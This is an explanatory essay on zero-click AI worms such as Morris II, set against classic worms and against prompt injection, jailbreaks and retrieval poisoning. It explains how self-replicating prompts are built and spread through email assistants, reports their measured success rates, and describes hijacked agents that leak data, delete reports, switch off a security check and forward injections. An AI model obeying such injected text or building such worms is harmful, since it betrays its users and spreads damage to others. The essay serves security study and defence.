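# Zero-click worms in generative AI ecosystems and how they differ from classic malware, prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning

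## Worms, zero-click attacks and AI agents

A zero-click AI worm is text or other input that makes an AI application copy it, act on it and pass it to other applications, without the attacker having to trick anyone into opening or clicking anything. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built one in a laboratory and called it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants running on language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write replies to the text they are given. Security researchers disagree about how new this threat is and how far it would spread outside a laboratory. Understanding their disagreement requires some terms from the study of malicious software (malware) and from the much newer study of attacks on AI applications.

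### Worms, viruses and Trojans

A worm is malware that copies itself to new hosts and then spreads from them. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, distinguished it from a virus in that a worm runs on its own, whereas a virus inserts itself into another program and runs only when that program does. A Trojan horse does not copy itself. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe it as a self-contained program that looks harmless but has a hidden malicious purpose. NIST's glossary entry for *virus* allows a copy to be "possibly changed", and the definition of a worm would need the same allowance to cover text that a language model rewrites as it spreads.

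In ordinary malware, a host is a machine that carries the worm and can pass it on. For an AI worm, the host is more often an application, such as one person's email assistant. People have long argued over the word. Eichin and Rochlis, two early analysts of the 1988 worm, called it a virus because they considered the internet as a whole to be its host. Spafford replied that such a definition might require an advanced degree in biology, and that a plain one would serve computer people better.

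A worm can copy itself, spread to other machines, and deliver a payload, which is any harmful act besides copying. A program can do one of these without the others. One that fills a single disk with duplicates of itself copies without spreading. Spam reaches many machines but doesn't copy itself, because the spammer does all the sending. The first programs called "worms", which researchers at Xerox PARC described in 1982, moved between machines to do useful work. Spafford therefore wanted to name such programs by how they propagate, since intent and effect are often hard to judge.

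A hop is a worm's passage from one host to the next. Whether an outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of new hosts that each infected host infects. If R stays constant and uninfected hosts remain plentiful, one initial host leads on average to Rⁿ new infections at the nth hop. With R = 2, that makes 1,024 new infections at the tenth hop. With R = 0.5, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of two hosts, including the first, even if the worm works perfectly on each host it infects.

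### The Morris worm and ILOVEYOU

The first known copy of the Morris worm ran on a machine at Cornell University at about five in the afternoon of 2 November 1988, when the internet had some 60,000 computers. The worm could infect only two makes of machine, both running one family of the Unix operating system. It exploited flaws in two standard services, one that gave out information about users and one that routed mail. It also guessed passwords and used lists of trusted machines that let people log in from one computer to another without a password. On each newly infected machine, a 99-line program fetched the rest of the worm from the machine it had come from, and the new copy began looking for further targets. The worm spread without anyone having to open or run anything. Spafford found no code in it that would explicitly cause damage; the harm came from copies accumulating. The worm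 checked for other copies on the same machine, but one in seven skipped the check, and the load on a gateway computer at the University of Utah climbed to 100, when below 10 was normal. Administrators had interim countermeasures within twelve hours, and most machines were back on the network by 8 November. Spafford estimated that the worm affected under 5% of machines.

ILOVEYOU arrived in May 2000 as an email with an attached script, typically from someone the recipient knew. If the recipient ran the attachment, the script mailed itself to every entry in the machine's Outlook address books and overwrote certain types of files with copies of itself. CERT/CC (2000), a US computer security response centre, had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems by 8 May. The worm could spread by email only if a recipient ran the attachment. People who had not run it needed only to delete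 the message, according to *Information Security*, testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The worm also spread by other routes, including shared folders and a chat program. CERT/CC warned that some of the overwritten files might start automatically, which would run the worm again without anyone opening it.

The Morris worm was zero-click, meaning that the attacker didn't have to trick a victim into doing anything. ILOVEYOU was user-triggered. Mirai, which took over internet-connected devices in 2016, and WannaCry, which demanded ransoms in 2017, also spread from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. Users' earlier choices can still help a zero-click attack succeed. The Morris worm guessed weak passwords, and according to Spafford some sites reported that this had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. But a wary user has no chance to stop a zero-click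 attack by refusing to act, so advice like CERT/CC's in 2000 to leave unexpected attachments alone would not have helped against the Morris worm on 2 November 1988.

Malware categories can overlap. GAO, for example, called ILOVEYOU both a virus and a worm. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations not to spend much time sorting malware into the classic types, because most malware now mixes methods and one set of response procedures has largely replaced the separate procedures for each type. Their reasoning suggests testing any proposed new class of malware by asking whether defenders would have to do anything differently.

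### How an AI email assistant works

An email assistant like those Cohen and colleagues attacked drafts messages for its user, and to do that well it needs to look up information in the user's old mail. It does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds stored documents similar to a request and gives them to the model together with the request. Developers use RAG because a model's training data does not include the user's recent emails.

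Suppose a supplier emails Dana about a late delivery. Her assistant uses an embedding algorithm to turn the message into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and stores the vector in a database. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar vectors. In the design that Cohen and colleagues studied, the assistant does this automatically with new messages, so Dana does not have to approve the email first.

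A week later a customer asks where his order is, and Dana tells the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant turns the customer's message into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of each stored email. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The assistant selects the highest-scoring emails, perhaps ten, and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and Dana's request. This text is the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The model produces a draft, and the assistant shows it to Dana or, if its settings permit, sends it.

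The supplier's email about the late delivery will probably score high, as Dana would want, but its text then becomes input to the model that writes her mail. Anyone else who can email her may be able to add text in the same way, if their message resembles something she later asks about. The draft is also an email, so it may end up in the customer's mailbox, where a second assistant stores it in a second database. Cohen and colleagues call applications that exchange content in this way a generative AI ecosystem. The attacker they consider can only send a message to someone in the ecosystem, and has no knowledge of the model, the embedding algorithm or the stored mail. They name Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for Google Workspace as products with the relevant features, but they ran their experiments only on an assistant they built themselves.

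### Instructions and data in one stream

None of this would matter much if the model treated the supplier's email purely as information. Ordinary software can usually keep information and commands apart. A mail program displays the sentence "forward this to everyone" as text because it receives its commands by a different route. Programmers regard a failure of this separation as a bug, and the Morris worm used two such bugs to get into computers. The mail service had a debugging option that accepted commands in a place meant for an address. The user-information service accepted more input than it had room for, and the surplus overwrote memory and changed what the program did next. Programmers at Berkeley had published patches for both by the evening of 4 November.

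A language model receives the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the ten old emails by the same route, as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and computes each next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark off the parts, but the marks are also tokens, and only training makes the model likely to follow them.

OpenAI's user guide *Understanding prompt injections* explains that conversations with AI may now include content from many sources, including the internet. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions and adds monitoring and other protections, but it expects attackers to keep developing new methods. Training can make attacks fail more often, but it seems unlikely to eliminate the vulnerability the way a patch fixed the flaw in the mail service, because following instructions in text is a large part of an assistant's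 job. For example, an email that says "please confirm by Friday" contains an instruction that Dana may well want her assistant to follow.

### Agents and the attacks on them

An agent is a language model with tools that let it read data, send messages, change files or run programs. Dana's assistant is an agent even if it can only search her mail and write drafts, but it is more powerful if it can also send them.

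Prompt injection means getting an AI application to follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the application, and indirect when they arrive in content the application reads, such as an email or a web page.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its safety rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as role-play. The model's user often writes the jailbreak, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is normally the victim.

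Data poisoning means planting harmful content in data that a system learns from or looks up while running. Training poisoning changes the model itself, while retrieval or memory poisoning corrupts only the material that the application feeds to the model.

One malicious email can involve several of these attacks. It poisons Dana's database when the assistant stores it, becomes an indirect prompt injection when the model follows it, and may include a jailbreak to make the model more likely to do so. Earlier research on retrieval poisoning, which Cohen and colleagues review, had already shown that attackers could make an application give answers of their choosing, produce misinformation or fail to find relevant documents, but the damage stayed within that application.

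OpenAI classes prompt injection as social engineering, a term security people normally use for tricking humans. The comparison helps explain why the victim may not have to click anything. ILOVEYOU relied on people to run an attachment. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has to mislead only the model, which may read the message before Dana does. People disagree about whether such an attack still counts as zero-click if the assistant waits for Dana to ask for a draft.

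### Two kinds of AI worm

The press uses "AI worm" for two different things. One is the prompt worm, which copies itself as instructions that a language model reads and follows. Morris II is an example. Prompt worms infect AI applications and can spread only where those applications pass content to one another.

A model-driven code worm is ordinary software that uses a language model to choose and adapt its attacks on machines. It breaks into computers much as the Morris worm did, and its victims need not use any AI. The Morris worm carried a fixed set of break-in methods and a list of 432 likely passwords, and it was harmless to any machine where none of its methods worked. A worm that uses a language model could inspect such a machine and try a different attack.

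There are three views of these threats. Some people consider self-replicating prompts a new class of malware. Others think a prompt worm is prompt injection with a copying step, and that defenders should concentrate on the injection. A third group thinks code worms steered by language models are the larger danger.

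## The view that self-replicating prompts are a new class of malware

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Cohen and colleagues argue that a piece of text can do everything a worm does. If it can, it seems odd not to call it malware just because it consists of English sentences. Spafford's preference for naming such things by how they propagate also supports calling it malware.

They also argue that a self-replicating prompt is a kind of code. An ordinary prompt makes a model produce data, such as a summary or a reply, while a self-replicating prompt makes it produce another prompt, which the next model will follow. They compare this to the buffer overflow that let the Morris worm take over the user-information service by sending it more input than it had room for, and to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something like a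 name. In all of these attacks, the software treats text as instructions when it should have handled it as data.

### What a self-replicating prompt contains

The revised version of the paper, from January 2025, divides the prompt into three parts:

- *j*, a jailbreak, which makes the model willing to follow the rest of the prompt;
- *r*, a replication instruction, which has the model copy the prompt into its output;
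- *m*, a malicious instruction, which describes the harm, such as collecting private details from the other emails in the context.

Harmless text comes before and after these parts. Let *G* be the model, and let ‖ mean joining pieces of text end to end. Cohen and colleagues then define a self-replicating prompt as one for which

*G*(*pre*₁ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *suf*₁) → *pre*₂ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*₂ ‖ *suf*₂

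Here *pre* and *suf* are the harmless text, and *p*₂ is the payload that the model produces by carrying out *m*. The parts *j*, *r* and *m* appear on both sides. Since the output contains everything that made the first step work, it can serve as input for another step, and after *n* − 1 steps the result still has the same form:

*G*ⁿ⁻¹(*pre*₁ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*₁ ‖ *suf*₁) → *pre*ₙ ‖ *j* ‖ *r* ‖ *m* ‖ *p*ₙ ‖ *suf*ₙ

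In a real outbreak, each step would happen in a different person's application, with different emails around the prompt, so the prompt would have to keep working in contexts the attacker never sees.

Without *r*, the prompt would be an ordinary indirect prompt injection, which might do harm in Dana's assistant but would not spread from it. Without *m*, it would be a worm with no payload, rather like the Morris worm. Cohen and colleagues consider *j* the only part that is difficult to write, and they point out that people share working jailbreaks online.

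"Here Comes the AI Worm" calls these prompts polymorphic because many jailbreaks could serve as *j* and many kinds of harm as *m*. This is a slightly loose use of the word. Polymorphic malware normally changes its own code as it spreads, whereas Morris II is supposed to pass on *j*, *r* and *m* word for word. The payload does vary from hop to hop, because each model finds different private details and words them differently.

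### From user 1 to user 3

Morris II threatens an application that, like Dana's email assistant, accepts messages from other people, adds new messages to its database, uses retrieval to write messages, and exchanges them with other copies of itself.

The attacker (user 1) sends Dana (user 2) an email containing the prompt. Her assistant becomes a host when it stores the email in its database, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The email may stay there for weeks.

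Then user 3, a customer, writes to Dana, and she asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant retrieves the attacker's message along with related emails, and the model writes a normal-looking answer that also includes a copy of the prompt and some private details from the other emails. When Dana sends the reply, the customer's assistant stores it and becomes a host too. This can also happen without an incoming email, if Dana asks her assistant to write a new message or expand a short draft.

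Cohen and colleagues call this passive propagation because infecting Dana's assistant does not by itself spread the worm further. Dana must first send or receive a message on a subject close enough to the worm's text. The researchers still class the worm as zero-click, which is open to dispute.

The attacker sends only the first email and gets nothing back. The model writes the content of Dana's message, but the application sends it to the customer. In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues accordingly say the data theft is meant to embarrass people by exposing their secrets to their correspondents. An attacker who wanted the data for blackmail would need a different design. The same worm could also carry spam, propaganda or links to fraudulent websites, which don't require a reply to the attacker.

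### The form that forwards itself

The 2024 version of Morris II also came in an active form, in which an infected assistant immediately passes the worm on. It targets assistants in which the model determines what happens to each incoming email. Cohen and colleagues built one in which the model labelled each message as spam, as needing a reply or as worth forwarding, and the program acted on the label. If the label was "forward", the model also picked contacts who might be interested.

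An image attached to the email contained the hidden instruction. Very slight changes to its pixels made LLaVA, an open-source model that reads both images and text, produce the output that the program treats as an order to forward. The program then sends the email on, and the process starts again in the next mailbox. Nobody has to write to Dana or ask for a draft. However, the attacker needs access to the inner workings of the model (or of one similar enough) and must know which output makes the program forward a message, neither of which the text-based form requires.

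The demonstration used a genuine sales email from a drone manufacturer. The assistant labelled the original as spam but marked the version with the altered image for forwarding. LLaVA was then run 80 times to see which contacts it would choose from a pool of eight emails from one researcher's account. It chose the correspondents in the first three positions in fewer than 34% of runs and those in the last five positions in more than 50%. So the order in which the program listed the emails affected where the worm would go next.

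They did not measure how the active form performs over a series of hops, reasoning that a program that obeys the label is certain to forward the message. The active form also does not quite fit the idea of a self-replicating prompt. They tuned the image to produce a short command to forward, which contains no copy of the image, so the mail program's forwarding function does the copying. In a separate test on ten pictures of worms (the animals), they tried to make LLaVA output passages of 1 to 64 tokens, and the success rate fell as the passages got longer. Images may therefore suit short commands better than complete self-replicating prompts.

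### The 2024 tests of the passive form

To test the passive form, Cohen and colleagues took 50 emails from one researcher's academic account, 25 received and 25 sent, and added the worm. They had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro write replies to the received emails, and varied the number of stored emails in the context from 5 to 50. A hop counted only if the assistant retrieved the worm and the model then copied it and leaked at least one private detail. The results for Gemini Pro were as follows.

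| Emails in the context | Chance of retrieving the worm | Copying and leaking succeed once the worm is in the context | Incoming emails per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |

A larger context is more likely to include the worm, but the model is then less likely to carry out the worm's instructions in full. The worm spread best at medium context sizes. GPT-4 also copied the worm perfectly in small contexts but much less often in large ones. The worm's position in the context made no difference with GPT-4, but it mattered a good deal with Gemini Pro once the context reached 30 emails.

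These results come from one person's small mailbox. A context of 50 emails included nearly everything the assistant had stored, so the high retrieval rates in the bottom row are not very surprising.

### The 2025 tests on Enron emails

The revised paper dropped the image-based form and tested the passive one on a larger scale. A version of the paper appeared at a leading security conference later in 2025. Cohen and colleagues used internal emails from Enron, a failed energy company, which researchers often use as data. They randomly picked 20 employees, with 100 emails each, and put the worm into every mailbox. Gemini 1.5 Flash then performed three tasks, with 1,000 runs each: writing a new email from a subject line, expanding a draft, and replying to a received email.

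They calculated the combined success rate by multiplying the rates of retrieval, replication and payload. Only an exact copy of *j*, *r* and *m* counted as replication, though an altered copy might also have worked. A single leaked item counted as a successful payload. With 20 emails in the context, the combined rate was around 20% for replies and expanded drafts. It was lower for new emails, because a subject line gave the assistant little to match against the worm. They therefore expected the worm to reach a new client once in every five emails that a user sends or receives.

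That figure depends on choices that favoured the worm. Its email opened with the first paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron, to resemble Enron employees' mail. When the assistant retrieved 70% of a mailbox, it found this version 77.1% of the time, but found a version that opened with generic greetings only 19.5% of the time. Random selection would have included either version about 70% of the time.

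The size of the mailboxes probably matters even more. Retrieving 20 emails at random would include the worm about 20% of the time in a mailbox of 100, but only 0.2% of the time in a mailbox of 10,000. In the larger mailbox, the attacker would have to write something that resembled the victim's later correspondence. Cohen and colleagues think naming the target organisation makes this easier, which seems plausible for a targeted attack, but a worm tailored to Enron would presumably match less well after it spread to another company. The attacker also can't choose the embedding algorithm. When the assistant retrieved 60% of a mailbox, it found the worm 57.1% of the time with Google's algorithm and 19.9% with the smallest of the alternatives.

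These figures also come from an assistant the researchers built from published example code, not from a commercial product. The researchers used their own assistant to avoid releasing a worm.

Another experiment tested whether the prompt survives repeated copying. Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each line, so that the email the model wrote for one employee became input for the next. They placed the worm in the context themselves at every hop, so the results don't account for the chance that an assistant never retrieves it. The worm both replicated and carried out its payload more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on context size.

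They repeated this with four models and ten emails in the context. At the 20th hop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm and delivered the payload almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate had fallen to 64%. If Gemini's rate fell by the same proportion at every hop, it succeeded about 98% of the time per hop. Copying therefore looks like the easy part of the attack, at least with these models. Models that are better at following instructions may also be better at copying worms, though four models are too few to tell.

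The worm copied itself more reliably than it collected accurate data. When the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash collect only email addresses, 26% of the addresses in its output appeared nowhere in the ten emails it had read, and with 100 emails the share rose to 37%. Often the model had seen a person's name and made up an address for it.

Newer models can still leak stored emails. *LeakDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that extract data from RAG systems, also used Enron emails. Whether an attack works can depend on the model. One attack scored 88.3% on the benchmark's leakage measure with Gemini 3 Flash but 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, though a different attack reached 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. These attacks only had to extract data, not copy themselves, so the results don't show whether Morris II would spread among current assistants.

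In 2024, Cohen and colleagues predicted that AI worms would appear in real products within a few years, perhaps two or three. They reasoned that the necessary infrastructure and jailbreaks already existed, that companies were quickly building models into phones, cars and operating systems, and that attacks only get better. They contrasted their warning with a well-known 1996 paper on ransomware, which came out long before the internet and Bitcoin made such attacks practical.

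### From worms to promptware

Later papers extend the argument from worms to malware in general. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) uses the word *promptware* for prompts that attackers engineer to behave like malware. On this view, Morris II is one kind of promptware, and other kinds steal data or spy on the user.

Nassi and colleagues wanted to refute the belief that such attacks require rare expertise, expensive hardware or inside knowledge of the target. Using their own accounts, they attacked the public versions of Google's Gemini assistants and demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, which began with hidden instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The assistant read these instructions when the user later asked about his meetings or messages. Depending on the scenario, it then deleted calendar events, revealed the user's location, streamed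 video of him or turned on his boiler. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added several protections, including more requests for the user's confirmation. They estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

This partly answers one objection to Morris II, that nobody had tried it on a real product. In the Gemini attacks, the prompt spread from the assistant to other applications on the same device, such as the web browser or Zoom, whereas Morris II is supposed to spread between different people's applications. The attacks are good evidence that outsiders could hijack a commercial assistant in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that one hijacked assistant could have infected another.

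*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for this view. A kill chain lists the steps in an attack so that security teams can find places to interrupt it. The paper's co-authors include Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, and Ben Nassi, who also co-wrote the Morris II paper and the Gemini study. The three papers are therefore better read as one developing position than as agreement among three independent groups. The table shows the chain's seven stages and how Morris II fits them.

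| Stage | What it means for a prompt | Morris II |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The prompt enters the model's context | Arrives in an email |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse | Uses role-play |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt has the model find out what data and tools are available | None |
| Persistence | The prompt survives beyond a single session | Stays in the email database |
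| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | None |
| Lateral movement | The prompt reaches other agents, applications or people | Copies itself into outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attack does its harm | Leaks data or sends spam |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Reconnaissance comes later than in an ordinary intrusion, where the attacker studies the target before breaking in. A prompt can get into an application its author knows nothing about and then have the model gather information about it. Command and control depends on persistence, because the attacker can't keep steering an application that no longer retains the prompt.

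Brodt and colleagues believe that the phrase "prompt injection" obscures how much these attacks can do. People coined it by analogy with SQL injection, which suggests a single flaw in input handling that a good enough filter might fix. But SQL injection mostly affects a database, whereas an injected prompt can use whatever data and tools the application has. They add that with self-replication, one successful injection may compromise many systems.

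### What the survey of 36 attacks found

To show that the kill chain describes real attacks, Brodt and colleagues applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Many were demonstrations by security researchers, but at least one involved a real loss. In November 2024, somebody got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

No attack in the survey went through more than five of the seven stages. Morris II was the first to go through five, in March 2024. In the paper's table, 22 of the 36 attacks went through four or five stages, although the abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one" and the introduction as "at least fifteen".

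The paper describes a steady increase in the number of stages per attack. Its table gives an average of about 2.7 for the three attacks from 2023, 3.75 for the twelve from 2024 and 3.95 for the 21 since then. Nearly all of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average rests on only three cases. The survey also covers attacks that Brodt and colleagues considered prominent, and researchers have an incentive to demonstrate attacks more elaborate than earlier ones. The survey is good evidence of attackers' capabilities but doesn't measure how often they use them.

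Only two of the 36 cases used prompts for command and control. In October 2024 a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it check a web page for new commands, an attack he called ZombAI. In January 2026 an attack called Reprompt made a Microsoft Copilot session keep fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. Some other attackers used a prompt only to get an agent to run a program, then gained remote control through ordinary malware.

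Worms were uncommon too. The survey records lateral movement in 11 attacks, but these include cases like the Gemini one, where a prompt reached another application on the same device. It classifies only three attacks as AI worms: Morris II, a worm that spread among cooperating agents, and one that spread through code repositories. It also records self-replication for ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT from January 2026, which brings the total to four out of 36. Most promptware, then, doesn't copy itself, and the evidence that it works in commercial products is mostly about hijacking single applications.

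### How far the comparison with malware holds

A self-replicating prompt is comparable to malicious code, with the language model acting as the interpreter. The prompt in Morris II is text that does nothing until a model reads it, but ILOVEYOU was also text, a script that did nothing until Windows interpreted it, and it is widely accepted as malware.

Under Spafford's definitions, one might call Morris II a virus rather than a worm, since it can run only when another program, the assistant, is running. It would still be malware under that classification.

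A language model, however, is less predictable than a script, which does the same thing each time it runs under the same conditions. The model may ignore an instruction, shorten it or invent an email address. This unpredictability rarely affects ordinary malware, and it is why Morris II becomes less effective over 20 hops. A model's flexibility can also help the attacker, because a reworded instruction may work just as well as the original, while changing a few characters of a program will often break it.

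Malware often exploits a flaw in software. The flaw a prompt worm exploits is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports that current models generally still have this difficulty. But it is hardly a bug in the usual sense. When Cohen and colleagues reported Morris II to Google in January 2024, Google classified it as "intended behavior", though its AI security testers later asked for a meeting. Cohen and colleagues agreed that no bug in the models was to blame.

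The comparison is weakest on privilege. When the Morris worm guessed a password, it gained access to an account that had been closed to it, and the operating system then let it do more than before. A jailbreak gives an application no new permissions. It gets the model to do things that it would otherwise refuse but that the application already allowed. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that their "privilege escalation" doesn't involve user accounts or administrator rights in the conventional sense. They also accept that an attacker may not need this stage if the model would follow the prompt anyway. Even after a successful jailbreak, Dana's assistant can't send her mail to an address the attacker chooses if the application doesn't let the model pick the recipient.

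The concept of persistence applies to prompts much better. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between prompts that stay in a document store until a search retrieves them, as Morris II does, and prompts that get into an assistant's long-term memory. A prompt in long-term memory enters every new conversation, much as some malware starts whenever the computer does. Both kinds survive a restart. To remove one, someone has to find and delete the text, and a worm will have left more copies in other people's mailboxes.

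Brodt and colleagues define promptware as a family of prompts that behave like malware, but their subtitle calls it a "malware delivery mechanism", which is a different thing. Morris II is both, because the same text gets in, does the harm and spreads. In several of the other attacks in the survey, the prompt only got an agent to install ordinary malware, so the malware label fits those attacks less well.

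The label is useful if it would change what defenders do, which is the test that Souppaya and Scarfone's advice suggested. The kill chain helps here because it covers what happens after an injection succeeds. A team that thinks only about prompt injection will try to keep hostile text out of the context or stop the model from obeying it. Brodt and colleagues found a good deal of work on both, but only three types of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. If some injections will always succeed, it makes sense to ask what they can do next, and in particular whether the prompt can spread.

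The clearest example of a worm-specific defence is the Virtual Donkey, a filter built by Cohen and colleagues that compares a model's output with its input and raises an alarm when long passages match. It would be of little use against a prompt that steals data once and stops, and there would be little reason to build it without worms in mind. Most other defences in the kill chain are less specific. Limiting an agent's tools or asking the user to confirm risky actions would help against any injected prompt, whether or not it copies itself.

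## The view that a prompt worm is prompt injection with a copying step

Morris II became news at the start of March 2024. On March 4, Bruce Schneier quoted some of the coverage in a blog post, *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, and added only two sentences of comment. He called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection" but said it was still neat to see it working.

He did not explain that remark, but the argument is easy to supply. A model that can't reliably tell instructions from data will follow some of the instructions in the mail it reads. An attacker who can get Dana's assistant to reveal a customer's phone number can probably also get it to repeat a paragraph, which is one of the easiest tasks for a language model. Morris II therefore needs only the flaw that every indirect prompt injection exploits, and the replication instruction *r* is just another injected instruction. The tests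 of Morris II fit this view, since copying seemed to be the easy part of the attack.

People who hold this view don't consider prompt worms a new kind of attack, but they may still think prompt injection is a very serious problem. They object to a separate category for worms because it draws attention to the copying and away from the prompt injection flaw.

The flaw is also older than language models. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* presented Morris II as a version of the problem behind the Morris worm 35 years earlier, "data overlapping with control". Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's readers, commented that he expected such attacks never to go away, because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, keeps instructions and data on the same tape. But that argument would also rule out fixes that programmers have already made in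 ordinary software. They can prevent SQL injection, for example, by sending the database its commands and the user's input separately. Developers have no equally dependable method for language models, and OpenAI calls resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem".

### Schneier's later position

Schneier later co-wrote the 2026 kill-chain paper, which calls promptware a new class of malware. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are partly compatible. Every attack in the kill chain starts with an injection, and the spread to other people's applications comes later, so a worm extends a prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues put promptware and prompt injection in the same column of a table comparing these attacks with older ones such as SQL injection. That column gives one root cause, the lack of separation between instructions and user input, and lists worms among the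 possible outcomes, alongside spyware and cryptocurrency theft.

It seems that Schneier still accepts the deflationary account of the flaw but no longer thinks "prompt injection" is an adequate name for everything attackers build on it.

Cohen and colleagues see a difference in kind between a self-replicating prompt and other prompt injections, because a self-replicating prompt makes a model produce another prompt. But agents routinely write prompts for themselves. When a long task threatens to overfill the context, many agents summarise the work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has drawn attention to an OpenAI report on models in training that planted instructions for themselves in these summaries. Brodt and colleagues also describe injections that leave a conditional instruction in the application's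 own context for the model to carry out at a later step. In both cases a model's output works as a prompt without spreading to another host, whereas a worm's output has to reach somebody else's model.

### Spreading injections before Morris II

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They listed what an attacker might do with such an injection, including data theft, fraud, manipulated answers and the spread of malware. Under malware they included prompts that act as worms.

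They also built a working example, an assistant that could read and send email and look up the user's contacts. An injection in an incoming message made the assistant send the same injection to other people, whose own models might then read it. They gave no success rates and did not follow the text through a series of mailboxes, which Cohen and colleagues later did.

The paper by Greshake and colleagues supports the deflationary view. They described spreading injections the year before Morris II, and they needed no new category for them because spreading was one of several things an injection could do. But they also described prompts as programs that run on a language model, much as ordinary programs run on a computer, so supporters of the malware view could cite the same paper.

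### What people use injections for

Prompt injections outside the laboratory mostly serve modest purposes. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* compares them to the white-on-white keywords that website owners once used to try to fool search engines. In July 2025 journalists found that scientific preprints by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to be favourable. In February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favourable mentions of themselves in the memories of AI assistants. A study of 196,682 CVs found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them. In July 2026 a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut added instructions to AI systems in tiny white type to a court filing, and the court sanctioned him.

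None of these people had much reason to make their instructions copy themselves. A job applicant who wants to influence one employer's software gains nothing if his instructions spread to the employer's correspondence with other people. Even an attacker who wants many victims may not need a worm. Brodt and colleagues note that one poisoned web page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort by the attacker. A popular page might reach more assistants than a worm that has to spread from one mailbox to the next.

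These cases are weak evidence about the future because they come from people who wanted to promote themselves, and people who write malware have different aims. But the cases suggest that a defender who prepares only for worms will miss most of the injections that arrive.

### OpenAI's search for injections that copy themselves

If a prompt worm is an injection with a copying step, a system that can find ordinary injections should also find worms when someone adds copying to its goals. OpenAI ran roughly this test and reported the outcome in *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* (25 September 2026).

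OpenAI describes GPT-Red, its automated attacker, as a model that works towards a goal by sending a prompt, observing how the target responds and trying again. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article on a Chinese IT trade site, reports that the self-replicating injections were discovered in June 2026, while OpenAI was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The researchers kept the usual goals for a prompt injection but also required it to make the target repeat the injection where others could read it. The targets were agents working on practice tasks, especially tasks involving connected services such as email and calendars.

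In the simplest case, a user asked the agent to answer an email from his personal trainer's assistant and arrange the next session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole message in the answer, with a technical excuse for the quotation. The agent did both, so its reply contained the instructions, and any agent that read the reply would see them too.

The second case involved files. A user told the agent to make a spreadsheet from a set of data, include no external links and ask no further questions. The data contained a fake system warning, which led the agent to delete some reports and then write the text of the attack into a file. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, also mentions variants that copied themselves into code comments. In one test,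 an agent changed a software project's build script and switched off a security check.

The third case took place over several steps in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first message directed the agent to other material that seemed relevant, which was not a forbidden request. That material contained more of the attacker's instructions, and each step took the agent a little further from the user's request. The agent eventually sent "froges", tokens of recognition for colleagues, to people the attacker had chosen, and forwarded the injected message.

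CBINEWS calls the Slack attack "multi-hop", but those hops are successive readings by one agent during one task, not transfers between hosts. We therefore can't tell from them whether the worm would have survived in a second person's agent.

In the email and file cases, the attacker and the target were both GPT-5.4-mini models. In the Slack case, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's programming tool Codex found the attack on another copy of GPT-5.5. The attacks therefore did not require a large model to attack a much smaller one. The finding depends on OpenAI's training and test environments, where the tools were simulated and no real mail or files were at risk. OpenAI reported no sign of such attacks in real incidents.

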